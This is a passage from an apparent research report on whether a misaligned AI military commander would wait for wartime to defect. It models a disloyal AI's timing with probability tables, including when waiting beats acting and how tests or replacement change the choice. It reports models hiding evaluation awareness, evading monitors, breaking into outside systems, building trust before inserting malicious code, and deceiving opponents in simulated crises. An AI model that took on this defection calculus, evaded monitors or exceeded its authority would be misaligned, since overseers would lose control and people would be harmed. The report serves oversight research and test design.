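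Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, so a launch isn't always final. After the F/A-18 incident, an Army board recommended reprimanding the headquarters officer for failing to do so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crew had acted as the Army had trained it to and he doubted that it knew what it had hit. The operators had only seconds to abort the interceptor and did not know that they needed to.

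Software attacks can also spread beyond anyone's control. Scharre contrasts NotPetya, a Russian worm that spread beyond Ukraine and caused $10 billion in damage, with Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet reached computers in 150 countries but did no collateral damage, because its makers had built in safeguards before releasing it. Similarly, if an AI commander's act would become permanent within minutes, people have to control it by deciding beforehand whether the AI may do it.

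The shorter time for correction is one of the stronger reasons to think that wartime defections would be harder to reverse. If an AI skews a defence plan in peacetime, a cabinet can correct it at any time before an attack. During a bombardment, the same plan can lead to the loss of a city within the hour. However, a plan skewed in peacetime also does permanent damage during the war if nobody notices the problem beforehand.

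### Whether authority comes back after the war

A disloyal AI might do nothing permanent during a war except acquire more authority. The cabinet could then take that authority back in peacetime, with working communications and no raids. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, gives a reason to doubt that it would. Higgs argued that the American government grew abruptly during the two world wars and the Depression, then shrank afterwards, but not to where it would have been without them. By then people were used to the new powers, and officials and businesses had an interest in keeping them. For example, employers still deduct income tax from American wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943.

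Critics doubt that emergencies only expand government power. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that many emergency powers lapse, and that proponents of the ratchet theory haven't adequately explained what would prevent this. The United States abandoned rationing and most price controls within about two years of the Second World War and demobilised most of its forces. Government may also have grown for other reasons. Sweden stayed out of both world wars but still built a larger state relative to its economy than the United States did. Higgs never claimed that every emergency power survives, but these cases make it hard to predict which ones will.

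In the Patriot's case, a restriction outlasted the war. In 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, the Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot launch. People may keep an arrangement made in a crisis whether it gives a machine more authority or less.

An AI commander that won a war would come out of it with a larger role. Ministers would credit it with saving the country, and the crews who could replace it would have lost skills over years without practice. Ministers might even ask the AI whether the country still needed it. Overseers might be least likely to stop this kind of defection after the war, because nobody would see a reason to take authority back, even though doing so would have become technically easier.

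### Testing whether a force can fight on alone

An armed force could measure much of this before a war by disconnecting its AI commander during exercises. A useful exercise would cut off both the AI and the network that carries its orders, without warning, in the middle of a simulated raid and leave the crews to finish the battle. Observers would record how long each crew took to regain control, how many missiles got through and how many friendly aircraft it fired on. They would then run the same raid with the AI in command. The difference in results would help them estimate *r*, although they would still have to judge how much extra damage the country could absorb before losing.

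Surprise matters because crews can master a familiar drill without being able to fight. Hawley criticises Patriot training for rewarding rote procedures, and reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests when events did not go as planned. He also warns that operators who supervise a machine lose their own skills, and that it is hard to prepare them in simulators for the extreme situations in which they would need to intervene. Success in a simulator is therefore weaker evidence than success in the field.

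The force should also test the order to stop. Sending it to 20 batteries in each of three surprise drills would give 60 results. If the order failed 5% of the time, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, as with the 60 record checks in the last section. But that figure assumes that each battery fails independently, and one jammer could block all 20 at once. The force should therefore hold some drills under the heaviest jamming it can produce.

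A force could also track how well it would manage without the AI by counting the operators who had controlled a battery by hand in the past three months and logging how crews performed whenever a fault or software update took the AI offline. During a war, it could return one battery at a time to its crew for a night, which would keep people in practice without exposing the whole country. If the number of qualified operators fell every year, removing the AI would weaken the country's defences more each year, even if the AI had never done anything suspicious.

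Someone outside the units should keep these records. In December 1962, Soviet submarine commanders drafted a report on their mission that left out the incident on B-59, and the National Security Archive says they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. An armed force that has spent heavily on an AI commander would have a similar reason to leave out a night when its crews could not manage without the AI. The full results would have to stay secret because they would show an enemy how much it could gain by disabling the AI. But a legislature could send its own cleared inspectors to watch the drills.

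## Whether a misaligned AI would wait for a war

An armed force can practise fighting without its AI commander at any time, but it can't predict when it will have to do so. If a disloyal AI defected at its first opportunity, it would probably do so in peacetime, because most countries spend far more time at peace than at war. Wartime oversight matters most if the AI would behave well for years and then defect in a crisis.

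### Reasons to wait

The obvious reason to wait for a war is that a defection would be more likely to succeed. In the opening section's invented figures, the chance of success is 46% in a quiet week and 88% on the worst night of a war. The influence-seeking systems in *What failure looks like* would wait for the same reason.

A war is also hard to stage as a test. Researchers can set up an apparently unguarded server in an afternoon and watch whether an AI breaks into it. An AI that knows this has reason to distrust any tempting opportunity. To fake a war, researchers would need months of radar tracks, casualty lists, fuel shortages and messages from thousands of people, all consistent with one another. An AI commander that saw all this could be fairly confident that the war was real. Its overseers could still plant a false opportunity during a real war, but few would have the time.

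### The risk of being replaced first

While the AI waits, its government may retrain it or replace it. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of war and, if no war comes, a chance *r* that a loyal system takes the AI's place. The chance that war comes first is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + *r* − 0.1 × *r*).

Multiplying this by 88% gives the chance that waiting ends in a successful defection.

| Yearly chance of replacement (*r*) | Chance that war comes first | Chance of success if the AI waits | Chance of success if it acts now |
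|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| 10% | 53% | 46% | 46% |
| 20% | 36% | 31% | 46% |
| 50% | 18% | 16% | 46% |

An AI that cared only about its chance of success would wait if *r* were below about 10% and act at once if *r* were higher.

Other dangers make waiting less attractive. A rival AI with different aims might seize power first, which would have much the same effect as a higher *r*. War also threatens the data centres and power stations that the AI runs on. If there were a 20% chance that the enemy destroyed them before the AI could benefit, the break-even point would fall from 10% to about 6%. The humans might also be harder to overcome. A headquarters might be half empty on a holiday in peacetime, but in a war it has armed staff on duty all night, and its units may already have dispersed. If such precautions brought the wartime chance of success below 46%, the AI would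 have no reason to wait.

Distrust of tests has the opposite effect. If half of the apparent opportunities in peacetime were traps, the chance of success in a quiet week would drop to 23%, and waiting would be better up to an *r* of about 31%. Convincing tests therefore protect a country in peacetime, but they also give a disloyal AI more reason to wait for a war. An AI commander might help cause a war, for example by exaggerating a neighbour's preparations. If it could double the yearly chance of war to 20%, the break-even point would rise from 10% to about 23%.

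AI companies now replace their leading models within a year, and Hegseth wants the military to have new ones within 30 days of release. If a loyal successor arrived every year, waiting would succeed only about 9% of the time. But replacement stops a disloyal AI only if the successor has different aims. CNAS warns that a misaligned model helping to develop later models could generate training data that reinforces its own tendencies. If nine in ten successors inherited the old aims, each yearly replacement would have at most a 10% chance of being loyal.

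The table also leaves out what the AI loses if its overseers catch it. If that loss is as large as the gain from success, the defection threshold described earlier is 50%. Overseers have a 54% chance of catching the AI in a quiet week, so it would not defect then and could gain only by waiting. Frequent replacement would protect against such an AI, since raising *r* from 5% to 50% would cut the chance of a successful defection from 61% to 16%, but it would mostly make a reckless AI defect sooner.

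### Whether models can tell a test from the real thing

An AI can wait for a real opportunity only if it can distinguish one from a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking for statements of suspicion in the model's written reasoning. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicion more than 80% of the time on some misalignment tests, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

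Training seems to make models recognize tests more often, even when it isn't meant to. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that they found a large increase after reinforcement learning meant only to improve capabilities. The paper also cites a finding that extending one stage of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in an open model.

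In the latest results, how often models voice suspicion varies a great deal with the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in tests of whether models exploit loopholes. Rates were much higher when Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra voiced suspicion in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

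All these figures are lower bounds, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But the rate of raising the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% in Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6, so someone who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling.

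Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect hidden suspicion from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They tried three families of detection methods, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. But the sign is an imperfect label. With no special instructions, the model added it to 91% of answers in a standard multiple-choice exam but to none in a set of scenarios that test AI agents for misalignment, even though the original model had suspected a test in 13.5% of those scenarios. The poor label may therefore explain some of the methods' failures, but overseers of an AI commander would have no such label to work with.

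### Whether suspicion changes what models do

A model that recognises a test might not act on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites experiments on open models in which voiced suspicion of being tested had little effect on answers, and an experiment in which suspicion made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. CNAS reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness.

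The Sonnet result should worry overseers who rely on tests, but it falls short of strategic waiting. Training may just teach a model to be careful in situations that resemble tests. An AI that was waiting would also have to behave well now for the sake of something it wanted to do later.

Apollo's results for Astra show how a test is weakened when a model suspects it is being tested. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that, because Astra was more often aware of being tested, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. Astra's written reasoning is also less revealing than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating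 information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell it to.

Models can make the opposite mistake and take a real setting for a test. The UK AI Security Institute notes in Astra's system card that other companies' models, in earlier security incidents, wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then exceeded their authority. An AI commander that made this mistake in a war might attack a real target because it thought nobody could get hurt. A disloyal one might instead stay obedient through a real crisis because it suspected a test.

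Test designers are also getting better at imitating ordinary work. OpenAI had a model compare real coding sessions with versions in which Astra wrote the last turn and another model simulated the tools. The judge picked the simulated version as real 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. A month of war is much harder to imitate than a turn of coding, but a country that has fought for a month can build tests from its recordings, so its first war might be the only one that an AI could easily recognise as real.

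### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates leading models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

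Agents with that motive had no need to wait, because their aim concerned the test itself, and they acted during it. They are better described as opportunistic, since they used access they weren't meant to have when it seemed useful for the task. Some may also have misunderstood what OpenAI allowed. OpenAI says misaligned behaviour in coding work generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from assuming that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed.

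The incident is better evidence for two of the report's other concerns. Hundreds of agents built on the same technology went wrong together, as they would in a common-cause failure. The overseers were also slow to notice, even without a war. OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but it was not using them in this setting.

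OpenAI later tested a similar temptation by giving models extremely difficult cybersecurity problems with an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. An AI that respects limits would leave the target alone, but so would one that was waiting for a better opportunity. In its reasoning, Astra often considered how the test might work, particularly whether OpenAI had made the problem impossible on purpose, so its record doesn't establish which kind of AI it is.

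The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from the same model. It simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A patient AI that suspected it was being tested would have avoided attacks that could lose its overseers' trust. However, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it may have thought the attacks were harmless.

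Some of those runs did show a limited kind of patience. Astra made useful contributions to a simulated software project to earn the trust of the project's developers, then tried to get malicious code accepted. This resembles a small-scale treacherous turn, except that Astra was deceiving strangers in pursuit of an assigned task and the whole plan fitted within one simulation. Still, it suggests that a model can work out for itself that earning trust first makes an attack easier.

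OpenAI also looked for longer plans. It simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 serious acts, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, but none as part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor would have recognised every such plan, this result would imply with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind. But the monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which has become less revealing. In one of the serious acts OpenAI describes, Astra found a secret password-like token and immediately used it to read messages for its task. An AI preparing to act later would have more reason to keep the token and say nothing.

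### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), who studies war at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

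The models often did not do what they had announced. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced in 70% of its moves at middle levels and 60% at high ones. Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust while little was at stake and exploited it later. The pattern fits that reading, but in the passage he quotes as Claude's admission, Claude explains only why it escalated, not why it had announced something milder.

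GPT-5.2 came closest to waiting. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn before the deadline. A random accident in the simulation turned this into all-out nuclear war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but he leaves open whether it meant to. The attack it chose matched the intention it announced that turn. The opponent was surprised partly because it couldn't see the announcement before making its own move.

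A deadline that turns a losing position into certain defeat could produce the same behaviour even if the model had no plan. GPT-5.2 may have preferred restraint until it meant losing. Payne recommends testing models both with and without time limits for this reason, though he notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. His findings support CNAS's view that war can bring out behaviour that calmer tests miss. Overseers who saw an AI commander change in this way might wrongly conclude that it had been waiting for years, when the crisis had changed what it was willing to do.

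When a simulated accident escalated a model's move, only that model knew the escalation was unintended. After one such accident, Claude wrote that it "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A defecting AI commander could similarly hide a deliberate act among the errors and confusion of a war.

In all these cases, the models were deceiving an opponent. They played the leaders, so they had no government above them to mislead, and they explained their plans in the private reasoning that Payne collected. Armed forces expect a good commander to deceive the enemy. The study shows that models can manage a reputation and strike unexpectedly, but it isn't evidence that they would use those skills against their own side. A different version of the study could put a head of government above each model and require the model to report its plans. Researchers could then compare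 the reports with what the model did, especially when the head of government ordered it to accept a defeat.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly, and that newer models may behave differently. The models also received all their information about the crisis through a text prompt, and had no real forces or data centres to lose.

### What would count as evidence of waiting

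CNAS found little research on whether military settings make models misbehave more. It recommends building test environments that closely imitate national security systems, and compares these environments to the cyber ranges where armed forces practise computer attacks. They could help distinguish a model that is strategically waiting from one that is loyal or opportunistic.

The most informative experiment would give the model a small chance to exceed its authority today, and vary whether a much better chance seems likely next month and whether the model expects its developers to replace it before then.

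| What the model expects | Loyal model | Opportunistic model | Waiting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better chance later | Refrains | Acts | Acts if the chance is good enough |
| A better chance next month | Refrains | Acts | Refrains |
| A better chance next month, but replacement next week | Refrains | Acts | Acts if the chance is good enough |

A drop in misbehaviour in the second row that disappeared in the third would be evidence of waiting. If the rate fell from 4% to 1%, researchers would need about 420 runs in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the fall. That is quite practical, since Apollo ran one of its tests on Astra 10,000 times. Researchers could use a simulated war with jammed links and exhausted overseers as the better chance, and compare it with an equally good chance in peacetime. If a model waited only for the war, that would support the wartime claim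 more directly than any evidence so far.

Another sign of waiting would be a model collecting passwords that its current task didn't require, or mentioning in its private reasoning that it should postpone an act until oversight was weaker. If a model that could plan over months passed up a good opportunity, that would suggest it wasn't waiting, provided researchers had strong evidence that it believed the opportunity was real and its last. It would also be somewhat reassuring if suppressing a model's evaluation awareness didn't change its behaviour.

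None of the behaviour described here establishes that today's models wait strategically for a war, but this is only weak evidence that more capable systems would not. Many current agents work on tasks that last hours or days, and have little occasion to plan for a crisis years away. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a future AI commander would wait for a war. Suppose it also thinks that today's models would have a 10% chance of showing signs of this if the future commander would wait, and no chance if it would not. Seeing no signs should then lower the government's estimate only from 30% to about 28%.

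That reasoning can go too far, because someone who dismissed every clean result could never be proved wrong. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how often their tests catch a model that really does wait. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until they encountered a trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The experiment shows that harmful behaviour can stay hidden until it is triggered, but not that it would arise by itself, because the researchers had planted it.

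A military laboratory could plant a similar behaviour in several models, triggered by the outbreak of a simulated war, and have a separate team test them alongside loyal ones. If the team caught eight in ten of the planted models, a clean result on a new AI commander would reduce the government's 30% to about 8%. This assumes that an AI that had learned on its own to wait would be as easy to catch as the planted ones.
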